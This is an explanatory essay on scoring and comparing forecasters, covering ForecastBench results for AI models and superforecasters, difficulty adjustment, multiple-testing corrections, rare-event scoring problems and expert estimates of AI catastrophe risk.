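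Forecasting also gets easier as the deadline approaches. Suppose that in June a bill has a 50% chance of passing, and by mid-December the chance is either 95% or 5%, depending on how negotiations went. Someone who reports the correct probability expects a Brier score of 0.25 in June and 0.0475 in December. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent reanalysis of ForecastBench data that a pseudonymous author posted on a forum in August, found that even ten days make a difference. Across 3,175 questions, market prices on the day forecasts were due had a Brier score of 0.0767, and prices ten days earlier scored 0.0843.

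A forecaster who can see a market price has a large advantage over one who can't. The organisers run some AI models twice on the same questions, with and without the price in the instructions. They report results on a scale where answering 50% to everything scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dominus found that the models' median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Even when the instructions omit the price, an AI system that can search the web may find it.

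Some economic forecasters do better in calm periods and others in turbulent ones, according to *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper. A record from two quiet years may therefore identify the wrong people to consult in a crisis.

The gap between two teams can change from season to season even when both answer the same questions. Wilson reports that in Metaculus's contests, the bot team trailed the professionals by 8.9 points per question in the last quarter of 2024 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, even though AI companies had released stronger models in between. The questions, the opponents and luck also changed, and we can't tell from the scores alone which mattered most.

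### Three corrections and what they assume

One correction is to score each forecaster against everyone else who answered the same question. Suppose Ana scores 0.17 on a hard question where the others average 0.20, and Ben scores 0.04 on an easy one where the others average 0.05. Ben's raw score is much better, but Ana beat the average on her question by 0.03, while Ben beat the average on his by only 0.01.

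This correction assumes the field is equally strong on every question. If the hard question attracted specialists, Ana's 0.03 understates her skill. If most of the field answered in June and Ben waited until December, his small lead may come entirely from the extra six months of news. The correction also gives skilled people little credit on near-certain questions. When everyone else says 2% and the event doesn't happen, nobody can beat the field by more than 0.0004.

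Another approach replaces the field with a reference forecast, such as a market price or a historical average. The evaluator can subtract the reference's score or calculate a *Brier skill score*:

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference's Brier score)

On the 57 resolved ForecastBench market questions that superforecasters answered, they scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003. They were 0.0173 better, and dividing that by the market's score gives a skill score of 17%. This ratio becomes unstable when the reference is nearly perfect. If the market scores 0.001 and a forecaster scores 0.003, the skill score is −200%, even though the scores differ by only 0.002.

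Comparing forecasters on different questions by their scores relative to a reference, such as the market price, is fair only if the reference is equally hard to beat on every question. Dominus found that it isn't. The average ForecastBench entry did best relative to the market when the price was near 50% and worst when it was near 0% or 100%. The difference between its best and worst results was 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. An entrant could therefore look better by facing more questions priced near 50%. The superforecasters did not benefit in this way, since adjusting for their mix of questions changed their result by only 0.0006.

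*Two-way fixed effects* can compare forecasters who have no questions in common, as long as others link them. The scores below are invented.

| Forecaster | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.08 | did not answer |
| Older AI model | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Newer AI model | did not answer | 0.13 |

The superforecasters' raw score is 0.05 better than the newer model's. But the older model scored 0.04 worse on the 2026 questions than on the other set. If it was equally skilled on both sets, the 2026 questions were harder by 0.04. Subtracting 0.04 from the newer model's score gives 0.09, which reduces the superforecasters' lead to 0.01.

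With many forecasters and questions, the evaluator fits an equation to all the scores at once:

score = forecaster effect + question effect + noise

The fitted effects are the ones that leave the smallest total squared noise. Adding 0.1 to every forecaster effect and subtracting 0.1 from every question effect would fit equally well, so by convention the question effects average zero. A chain of shared questions must connect every pair of forecasters, because otherwise there is no way to tell from the data whether a group was skilled or had easy questions.

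The equation gives each forecaster a fixed level of skill, which is doubtful for AI models because their knowledge of current events goes out of date. If half of the older model's decline came from outdated knowledge, the 2026 questions were only 0.02 harder. The newer model's adjusted score is then 0.11, and the superforecasters lead by 0.03 instead of 0.01. ForecastBench limits this problem by dropping models from its difficulty estimates once their training data ended more than a year ago. Each comparison in the chain also adds error. If both comparisons in the example have a standard error of 0.02, the combined one has a standard error of 0.028.

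The equation also assumes that a question is equally hard for everyone. A question about a central bank may be hard for amateurs but easy for an economist. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, adapted item response methods from educational testing, which can allow for some questions separating strong forecasters from weak ones more sharply than others. No such model can fully correct for people choosing their own questions. If a doctor answers only questions about epidemics, the adjusted score still reflects only forecasts about epidemics.

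ForecastBench estimates the difficulty of dataset questions with fixed effects and uses the market's own Brier score as the difficulty of each market question. The Institute tested this method on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for scores relative to the field, 0.78 for a version of the skill score and 0.64 for plain Brier scores. These results are a good reason to adjust for question difficulty, though the simulation could include only the complications its designers had thought of.

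### The 2026 dispute over ForecastBench

Superforecasters still led in October 2025, when Bastani and colleagues gave them an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They noted that the two had answered none of the same questions, because the superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and the model came out in February 2025. They also found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied the market prices included in its instructions. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and 26 of 122 matched exactly. They projected from a linear trend that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

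Such projections depend partly on the choice of scale. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced the 0-to-100 scale, which it calls the Brier Index. According to its *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, the change moved the projected date from March to May 2027, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

On 16 July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap between AI models and superforecasters had probably closed already. A system from Cassi AI, which gathers current information and combines forecasts from several models, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. Tests of equal accuracy gave one-sided p-values of 0.41 for that system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, so none of the differences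 was statistically significant.

The Institute qualified the claim. It had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the statistical link between those questions and current ones becomes less reliable over time. The results could also change as more questions resolved. The confidence intervals overlapped so much that the evidence was more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

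The intervals don't establish parity very firmly either. On market questions, Dominus puts Cassi's system 0.022 ahead of the market and the superforecasters 0.017 ahead. When the two margins of error are combined, the true difference could be anything from 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters' favour. A gap of 0.020 is as large as the superforecasters' overall lead over GPT-4.5 in 2025. A proper test of parity would check whether the whole interval fits within a tolerance set in advance, say 0.01 either way, and this interval is too wide to fit.

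Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead of AI. On 24 July, its *Not So Fast* objected that the Institute was comparing constantly improving AI systems with a single set of superforecasters' answers from July 2024. Those superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas the firm's clients pay for teams that discuss and revise. Its earlier critique, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, estimated that about eight people had answered each question, compared with 16 or more in even a basic commission. It added that AI developers now know the templates and data sources behind the dataset questions, which the superforecasters saw for the first time in 2024.

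In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch quotes the Forecasting Research Institute confirming the lack of shared questions, and Bastani and colleagues had already described the comparison as an extrapolation. The human score is fair for superforecasters answering alone and once, but a team might do much better. However, the comparison favoured the humans in one respect. A reader of the Institute's 2025 announcement pointed out that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. That advantage is smaller against Cassi's system, which combines several models.

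Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market. The firm says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. They were right, but the extra confidence improved their Brier score on that question by less than 0.01. Had they been wrong, their log score would have been infinitely bad. The test began with the November 2024 meeting, so it covers little more than a dozen decisions.

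Hatch wants a contest with the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules for both sides. The Institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but appears not to have published results yet. The Metaculus contests are the closest so far to the design Hatch wants. Professionals led those contests in spring and summer 2026 by small, statistically insignificant margins, which supports the Institute's claim of rough parity. Hatch correctly objects that Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, but this does not show that superforecasters would have done better.

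### Testing 527 entries at once

Dominus tested whether anyone on ForecastBench could beat the market. For each of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, the author calculated a 95% confidence interval for the entry's lead over the market price. Only two entries, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had intervals entirely above zero.

With so many tests, some entries will appear to win by luck. If all 527 were exactly as good as the market, about 13 would meet this threshold, because each has a 2.5% chance of a false win. But 437 were clearly worse than the market, which leaves 90 that might equal it. About two of those 90 would appear to win by luck, the same number that Dominus found.

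The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this. It limits the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of mistakes among the results that someone declares significant. To keep that share to 5% over 527 tests, the analyst:

1. sorts the p-values from smallest to largest;
2. compares the kth smallest with 0.05 × k/527;
3. finds the largest k at which the p-value is no higher than its limit, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it.

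| Rank | Entry | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cassi's system | 0.004 | 0.000095 |
| 2 | Superforecasters | 0.017 | 0.00019 |
| 3 | Next best entry | 0.035 | 0.00028 |

All three fail. The remaining p-values are above 0.05, the highest limit for any rank, so the procedure accepts no winners.

In the losing direction, the correction accepts 442 entries, five more than the uncorrected test did, because its limit rises as more results pass. By rank 442 the limit is about 0.042, which is looser than the uncorrected test's 0.025. The analyst therefore has to test winners and losers separately, as Dominus seems to have done. In a single combined list, hundreds of obvious losers would have loosened the limit enough for Cassi's system and the superforecasters to pass.

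Dominus argues that these two deserve an uncorrected test because other people had named them before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the Institute recruited as a comparison group before any of the questions resolved. The argument is much weaker for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out in July because it topped the leaderboard. Naming a hypothesis in advance only helps if the test uses new results, and most of the August data was probably the same as July's.

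The post describes the benchmark as the price given to entrants, but the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent and about 0.008 more accurate. Some of the 442 may therefore have beaten the price they saw. Dominus calculated the score an entrant would get by submitting the older price unchanged, and 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no higher.

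A forecast can score worse than the market and still be useful. A badly overconfident forecaster might know something that traders don't, and combining their forecast with the market price could then beat the market price alone. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, looked for such extra information in 25 ForecastBench rounds. It found almost none in the leading AI models' forecasts and about ten times more in the superforecasters'. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and its superforecaster result comes from a single round in July 2024.

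### How fixed forecasts lost 4.7 points

Between April and August 2026 the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6. They had made no new forecasts. Dominus traced the fall to the way ForecastBench converts an adjusted score into the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

The adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, so a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. C is the average difficulty of all market questions in the pool. As harder questions resolved, C rose by 37% and everyone's index fell.

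| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty, C | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI's Brier Index | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Best AI's adjusted score | 0.002 | −0.022 |

The best AI's adjusted score for April comes from running the formula backwards. Between the two dates, the humans' adjusted score stayed the same while the best AI's improved by 0.024. Comparing the index across those dates would suggest instead that the humans had become much worse and the AI slightly better. The ranking on any single date is unaffected, since everyone's index uses the same C.

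### When one event settles dozens of questions

Most of these calculations do not account for shared shocks, which can affect a large part of ForecastBench at once. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a breakdown of 6,402 ForecastBench questions, of which 3,220 came from one database of armed conflict and unrest and 509 from share prices. A market crash would settle dozens of the share-price questions in the same direction.

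The earlier correction for groups of related questions also works when the luck on any two questions in a contest has correlation ρ, so that all n questions form one group. If the luck on one question has variance σ², the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, compared with σ²/n for independent questions. This gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Questions | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.20 |
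|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 14 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 500 | 83 | 19 | 5.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 20 | 5 |

With a correlation of 0.05, going from 100 questions to 500 adds the equivalent of about two independent questions, and the total can never exceed the equivalent of 20, however many questions are added.

Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone forecasting American politics in 2025 from September 2024, before the presidential election. Suppose, for illustration, that the race is even and that each of 100 policy changes has a 90% chance under one candidate and a 10% chance under the other. An honest forecaster says 50% throughout and scores 0.25. A gambler picks a candidate and answers as if that candidate had already won. The gambler's expected score is 0.09 if the guess is right and 0.73 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.41. Yet the gambler beats the honest forecaster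 about half the time. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because the correlation between their outcomes is 0.64, which makes the 100 questions equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

Paleka and colleagues warn that the same thing can happen without deliberate gambling, when many AI systems with different biases compete and one system's bias happens to match the outcomes.

When two forecasters answer the same questions, the uncertainty in their comparison depends on how correlated their score differences are across questions. This correlation is usually smaller than the correlation between the scores themselves, but even a small one can change a close result. Dominus treated the 57 questions as independent and reported an interval of 0.002 to 0.035 for the superforecasters' lead over the market. If the differences had an average correlation of 0.01, the effective number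 of questions would be 37, and the interval would be a quarter wider and include zero.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods, with a new forecasting date for each. Everyone who forecast in September 2024 faced the same unknown election result, so changing only the resolution dates isn't enough. For the Institute's new comparison, several small superforecaster rounds a few months apart would provide more independent evidence than one large round with the same total number of questions.

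## Why rare events defeat ordinary scoring

If the events are rare enough, the worse forecaster will usually win even when the organiser gets everything else right. This is true even if all the forecasters answer the same questions on the same day and the questions are unrelated.

Two forecasters estimate the chances of 30 independent events, each with a true probability of 1%. Forecaster A says 1% every time, while Forecaster B says 0.1%, which is too low by a factor of ten. The chance that none of the events happens is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, and in that case B scores better under both of the usual rules. B's average Brier score is 0.000001 and A's is 0.0001 (lower is better), while B's average log score is −0.001 and A's is −0.010 (higher is better).

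Both rules are proper, so A has the better *expected* score. But A's whole advantage comes from the questions on which the event happens, and a short contest usually has none.

### How many questions it takes to tell who was right

On each question A either gains a lot on B, because the event happened, or loses a little, because it didn't. Write G for the gain, L for the loss and p for the true chance. A's lead on one question has

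expected value = pG − (1 − p)L

standard deviation = √(p(1 − p)) × (G + L)

Over n questions, the standard error of A's average lead is the standard deviation divided by √n. The expected lead therefore equals two standard errors when

n = 4 × (standard deviation / expected value)²

| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| A's gain if the event happens (G) | 0.0179 | 2.303 |
| A's loss if it does not (L) | 0.000099 | 0.00905 |
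| Expected lead per question | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| Standard deviation per question | 0.00179 | 0.230 |
| Questions needed | about 1,960 | about 1,070 |

Reaching the Brier figure would take 39 fifty-question Metaculus Cups consisting only of 1% events, and any correlation between the questions would raise that number. Even then, A would have only about a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant lead. For an 80% chance, the contest would need roughly 3,800 questions with the Brier score or 2,100 with the log score.

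The number of events matters more than the number of questions. When one forecaster is right and a second is too low by a factor of ten, the difference between their scores takes about 20 events to reach two standard errors with the Brier score and 11 with the log score, however rare the events are. If the true chance were 0.1% and the second forecaster said 0.01%, the Brier score would need about 20,000 questions. Weather forecasters have the same trouble, even though they can test their methods every day in many places. *Radar Maxima* (2025) reports that a year of results from a heavy-rain forecasting system gave only limited evidence about rain above 5 mm an hour, and less about heavier rain.

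These figures treat A's average lead as if it followed a bell curve, which is reasonable for thousands of questions and badly wrong for thirty. At 30 questions the bell curve gives B a 40% chance of being ahead on the Brier score, when the real chance is 74%. Counting events directly gives the exact answer:

| Questions | Chance that B leads, Brier score | Chance that B leads, log score |
|---|---|---|
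| 30 | 74% | 74% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 200 | 40% | 13% |
| 500 | 12% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 1% |

The Brier column rises between 100 and 200 questions because one event is no longer enough to keep A ahead. Each event gives A an advantage of 0.0179, which B makes up over 181 questions without an event. Under the log score, B needs 255 such questions. At 1,960 questions, the exact chance that B leads on the Brier score is 1.3%. The bell curve gives 2.3%, which is a good enough approximation at that size.

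Standard statistical methods can also give false confidence. If no event happened, B beat A by the same amount on every question, so the differences have a standard deviation of zero and a t-test makes B's win look certain. The bootstrap fails in the same way, since resampling a record without events only produces more records without events. An interval on rare questions means very little if two or fewer of the events happened, so an evaluator should check that count before trusting the interval.

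Tournaments reveal overestimates much faster than underestimates. Suppose a third forecaster says 10% each time, which is ten times too high. After only 20 questions, A is ahead of this forecaster 98% of the time on the Brier score and 82% of the time on the log score. But for a long time, a tournament of rare events rewards forecasters who underestimate the risk.

### Brier or log when probabilities are small

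In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score. Suppose an event happens one time in ten, and one forecaster always says 0% while another says 25%. The first is off by ten percentage points and the second by fifteen, so the first gets the better Brier score, by 0.0125 on average. Jewson finds this absurd, because the first forecaster has said that something that happens fairly often is impossible, while the second has only been imprecise in giving an unlikely event a lowish probability. The 0% forecast also scores better when the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and the other forecast is 1 in 400.

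Jewson's replacement is the likelihood, the probability that a forecaster gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. For independent questions, its logarithm is the sum of the log scores, so this amounts to using the log score. Jewson says that the 25% forecaster has the higher likelihood in every sample, but this is wrong for samples without events. There, the 0% forecaster gave a probability of 100% to everything that happened, which is the highest possible likelihood. When the true chance is 1 in 1,000, a contest of 100 questions has no events 90% of the time. The log score ranks these two forecasters more sensibly in the long run, but not in a contest without events.

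Jewson admits that the argument rests on intuition. A stronger argument is based on the decisions people make with forecasts. Suppose a precaution costs 0.5% of the loss it would prevent. It is worth buying if the chance of disaster is 1%, but someone who believes B's forecast of 0.1% won't buy it. If precautions of every price from 0% to 100% of the loss are equally common, the expected Brier penalty for a wrong probability is proportional to the average cost of such mistakes. B's error only affects decisions about precautions priced between 0.1% and 1% of the loss, which are a small share of the total, so the penalty is small. The log score corresponds to the same average with much more weight on very cheap and very expensive precautions. Most precautions that governments consider against catastrophes are cheap compared with the loss, so the log score fits those decisions better.

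The Brier and log scores also differ in how they treat overestimates and underestimates. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2012) proves that the expected Brier score is the same for an overestimate and an underestimate of equal size, while the expected log score is better for whichever forecast is closer to 50%. If the true chance is 1%, forecasts of 0.5% and 1.5% have the same expected Brier score, but on the log score the expected penalty for the error is about twice as large for 0.5% as for 1.5%. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) points out that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so knowing that a rule is proper isn't enough to choose between them.

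*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) recommends the log score for anyone who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones, because it makes forecasters think hard before giving an extremely low probability. However, a single event can then decide a whole contest. Suppose C is slightly better than D on 100 ordinary questions and leads by 2 points in total log score. On one further question, C gives a probability of 0.01% and D gives 1%, and the event happens. C loses 4.6 points to D on that question and finishes 2.6 points behind. It is hard to know whether C was foolish or unlucky, because one event is little evidence of whether the right probability was 0.01% or 1%.

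Mistakes in resolution make this worse. If officials wrongly declare that an event happened on one question in a thousand, the score of a forecaster who says 0.01% depends mostly on those mistakes. Organisers can set a floor on forecasts, such as 0.1%, which limits the penalty on any one question to 6.9 points. But the floor also gives forecasts of 0.1% and 0.001% the same score, and the log score was chosen to distinguish between them. It is safer to report both scores and show how the log ranking changes when the most influential question is left out.

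### A test with earthquakes

Seismologists have dealt with these problems for longer than people who forecast AI catastrophes. They divide a region into small cells, give each cell a probability of an earthquake over a set period, and compare the forecasts with what happens. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) examines how well different scores can rank such forecasts. Many of its examples use a true chance of 0.1%, close to what seismologists had estimated for a large earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, shortly before one struck in 2009.

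If an event's true chance is 0.1%, a forecast of zero has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.2%, even though the zero forecast's expected log score is minus infinity. In a more realistic case, researchers took a five-year forecast for Italy with 8,993 cells and treated its probabilities as the truth. Dividing every probability by 1,000 worsened the Brier score less than multiplying every probability by four did, but it worsened the log score much more.

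In an idealised contest with 10,000 cells, one forecaster gave every cell a 0.1% chance of an earthquake and the other gave every cell a third of that. Serafini and colleagues named a winner only when the 95% confidence interval for the difference in expected scores lay entirely on one side of zero. They calculated the interval exactly from the number of earthquakes, without assuming a normal distribution.

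| | Higher forecast wins | Lower forecast wins | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher forecast is right, Brier score | 20.8% | 0.05% | 79.1% |
| Higher forecast is right, log score | 30.3% | 0.05% | 69.6% |
| Lower forecast is right, either score | less than 0.01% | 15.5% | 84.5% |

When two forecasts differed threefold, 10,000 observations usually weren't enough to show which was better. The contest would produce about ten earthquakes if the higher forecast was right and about three if the lower one was, but the higher forecast needed at least 13 to win on the Brier score. The exact interval almost never favoured the wrong forecast, whereas a simple comparison of averages always produces a winner. Serafini and colleagues recommend doing this calculation before a contest to check whether it could distinguish the forecasts. An organiser of an AI-risk tournament could do the same in an afternoon.

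Earthquake forecasting contests had ranked models by the parimutuel gambling score, which rewards forecasters according to the ratio between their probability and the average of the competing forecasts. With three or more competitors, this score is improper, meaning that forecasters can expect to do better by reporting a probability they don't believe. When the average is too high, their expected score improves as their forecast approaches zero, even if it falls far below the true probability. In one test against a reference forecast five times too high, the correct forecast almost never won, and one a third as large won 33% of the time. Subtracting the other forecasters' average score doesn't create this incentive, because a forecaster's own forecast doesn't affect the amount subtracted.

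### What a quiet period shows

Two expert panels put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3% and 10%, but they had different events in mind. Suppose they had meant the same event, and that it doesn't happen by 2030. The first panel gave that outcome a probability of 99.7% and the second gave it 90%, so the result favours the first panel by 1.11 to 1. Someone who had thought the two panels equally credible would then put the chance that the first is the better guide at 53%.

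If the catastrophe does happen, the ratio is 10% to 0.3%, or about 33 to 1 in favour of the second panel. The same person should then be 97% confident in the second panel. It would take about 34 quiet periods to offset the evidence from one catastrophe.

If nothing happens by 2031, that will therefore not vindicate the lower estimate. A single quiet year is even weaker evidence, favouring the lower estimate by about 1.02 to 1 if the risk is spread evenly over five years. If both panels repeated their estimates for each new five-year period, and the periods were independent, it would take 30 quiet periods, or 150 years, to reach odds of 20 to 1. For human extinction, people could only ever observe evidence for the lower estimate, because no one would survive to observe the event.

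B's clear leaderboard win over 30 questions on which the event did not occur is equally weak evidence. The likelihood ratio is (0.999/0.99)³⁰, or only 1.3 to 1 in B's favour.

A record with no events can still rule out high probabilities. If the chance of an event is p on each of n independent occasions, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest p compatible with the record at the usual 95% confidence level. For small p, the result is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the *rule of three*.

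| Occasions without an event | Upper bound on the chance per occasion |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Thirty questions on which the event never happened are too few to rule out a 9% chance on each, let alone to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. The 3/n shortcut is too high for very short records (with three questions it gives 100%), so the first row uses the exact formula. A two-sided interval like the one Serafini and colleagues used gives a slightly higher bound, about 3.7/n.

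Applied to years instead of questions, the rule gives an upper bound on the yearly hazard rate. No two nuclear-armed powers have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so the upper bound is about 4% a year. A sensible best guess would be much lower. The bound also assumes that the danger was the same in 1962 as in 1995. That assumption fails completely for AI, because the systems people worry about are only a few years old and change every few months. Ten years without a catastrophe from weak systems would be almost no evidence about the risk in a year with much stronger ones.

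### Judging forecasters after a disaster

Most people hear about a risk forecast only after something has gone wrong. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in a case about their failure to warn the public. An appeals court later acquitted the scientists. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes both cases and shows why judging forecasts only after disasters rewards alarmist forecasts.

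In a simulation of 10,000 cases, two forecasters predict a number that varies around zero. One makes the best possible use of the available information. The other, called the extremist, always adds 2.5 to that forecast. Over all the cases, the extremist's average squared error is about ten times larger (6.96 against 0.67). On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist's error is smaller (1.61 against 2.12), so anyone who looked only at those cases would pick the worse forecaster.

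For yes-or-no questions, we can calculate how far such attention distorts an honest forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q, and that their score counts w times as much if the event happens as it does otherwise. Under both the Brier and log scores, the forecast with the best expected result is

wq / (wq + 1 − q)

A forecaster who believes the risk is 1%, and whose forecast will get ten times as much attention if a disaster happens than if it doesn't, does best by reporting 9.2%. If people check forecasts only after disasters, it is always best to report 100%.

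Low forecasts look good in a tournament where few or no rare events occur. A risk forecaster may therefore be tempted to give low estimates to rank well on the leaderboard, but high ones to attract press coverage.

Tichy (2023), *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends checking calibration by grouping forecasts according to what the forecaster said, never according to what happened. Tichy illustrates the mistake of grouping by outcome with a supermarket manager who looks only at products that nobody bought on a given day. Every forecast for those products will have been too high, even if the forecaster was perfect, because no forecast of sales can be below zero.

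Evaluators who care most about extremes have another option if forecasters give probabilities for a range of outcomes, such as more than 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million deaths. Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scores that emphasise the extreme part of the range. These scores stay proper because the evaluator fixes the weights in advance and applies them on every occasion, including those when nothing extreme happens. Extreme events remain rare, so evaluators still have little data on them.

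### Questions that close early if the event happens

Many risk questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline. If the deadline is in December and the event happens in March, forecasters get their scores in March, but if it never happens, they wait until December. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) show in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that this difference in timing alone can make honest forecasting a worse strategy than misreporting.

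Their example is a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game against Bob. If she wins the second, the match ends, and otherwise they play a third. If each game is even, Alice has a 75% chance of winning the match. A forecaster who prefers points sooner cares more about the case in which Alice wins at once, and in that case a higher forecast for Alice earns a better score. If points after the second game are worth 20% more to this forecaster than points after the third, the best forecast to give is 77% for Alice and 23% for Bob, whose true chance is 25%. Impatience pushes forecasts up on questions that can close early only with a "yes".

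The mathematics is the same as in the forecaster's dilemma, except that the extra weight comes from the forecaster's impatience rather than public attention. Hoga and Lehmann prove a similar result for forecasts of *when* an event will happen, where impatience pushes the predicted dates forward.

They compared two kinds of question on Metaculus to see whether real forecasters behave this way. Metaculus awards points as soon as a question resolves. One set had 775 questions with fixed dates, such as which party would control the US Senate after the 2022 election. The other had 798 questions that could close early only if the event happened, such as whether Ukraine would cut the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024. When forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on the questions that could close early.

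The two sets of questions covered different topics and might have attracted different people. Hoga and Lehmann therefore compared each of 202 active forecasters' own forecasts across the two sets and reweighted the forecasts to balance the topics, but the gap remained. For events that happened 70% of the time, the typical forecast was about 70% on fixed-date questions and 79% on questions that could close early.

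This is good evidence that forecasts on such questions run too high, but weaker evidence that impatience is the reason. To move from 70% to 79%, a forecaster would have to value points that arrive early about 1.6 times as much as points that arrive at the deadline. The median forecast in the data covered only 118 days, and few people would value early website points that much more over so short a period.

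Hoga and Lehmann think a cognitive bias is unlikely but concede that they can't rule one out. Forecasts were too low on a small set of questions worded the other way round, so that an early event meant "no". This counts against a simple habit of leaning towards "yes". But people who generally expect too much change would overestimate the chance that a government will fall and also underestimate the chance that it will survive.

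The study also shows little about very small probabilities. In its fitted model, the gap between the two kinds of question shrinks as forecasts get lower and disappears at about 7%. But the model is a straight line fitted mostly to larger forecasts, which makes it a poor guide to what happens near zero, so the effect on a 1% forecast is unknown. In any case, impatience could explain only a small part of the disagreement between estimates of 0.3% and 10%, because someone who believed 0.3% would have to value an early result 37 times as much as a late one before 10% became their best answer.

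Hoga and Lehmann prefer the simplest of the remedies they consider, which is to withhold all scores until the deadline, whether or not the event has already happened. But a forecaster who correctly predicted a disaster would still get credit from colleagues and journalists straight away, and if the deadline is decades away, the scores may come too late to motivate anyone.

Early closing can also mislead an evaluator even when every forecaster is honest. If a tournament has 100 ten-year questions, each about an event with a 10% chance of happening, about five of the events will have happened after five years, and only those five questions will have resolved. Among the resolved questions, events that forecasters put at 10% happened every time, so whoever gave the highest probabilities has the best score. Hoga and Lehmann avoided this by using only questions that had to be settled by the time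 they collected the data. Anyone scoring a tournament that is still running should likewise leave out every question whose deadline has not passed, even if it has already resolved.

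## What can be checked before the event happens

A tournament on rare events can't show who is right until some of the events happen, so anyone judging an estimate of AI catastrophe today has to test the forecasters on something else. Researchers have tried questions that resolve sooner, questions whose answers the organiser already knows, and predictions of what other forecasters will say. These tests help only if people who do well on them are also better at estimating the risk of catastrophe.

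### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 tournament to find out whether people who disagreed about existential risk could persuade each other. The 169 participants made forecasts in four stages. They worked alone first, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the last stage they read another team's arguments and could revise their forecasts again. Each team also wrote a summary of its members' reasons for high and low forecasts.

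For dates after 2030, the organisers could not wait for outcomes before paying people. They asked participants for their own forecasts and also for predictions of what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and rewarded those whose predictions came closest. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these final medians:

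| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in population below 5,000. The medians come from 88 superforecasters but only about 30 AI experts.

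The groups' estimates differed by a factor of 200 for extinction by 2030 and a factor of eight for extinction by 2100, but they agreed much more about priorities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters did so even though they thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI one.

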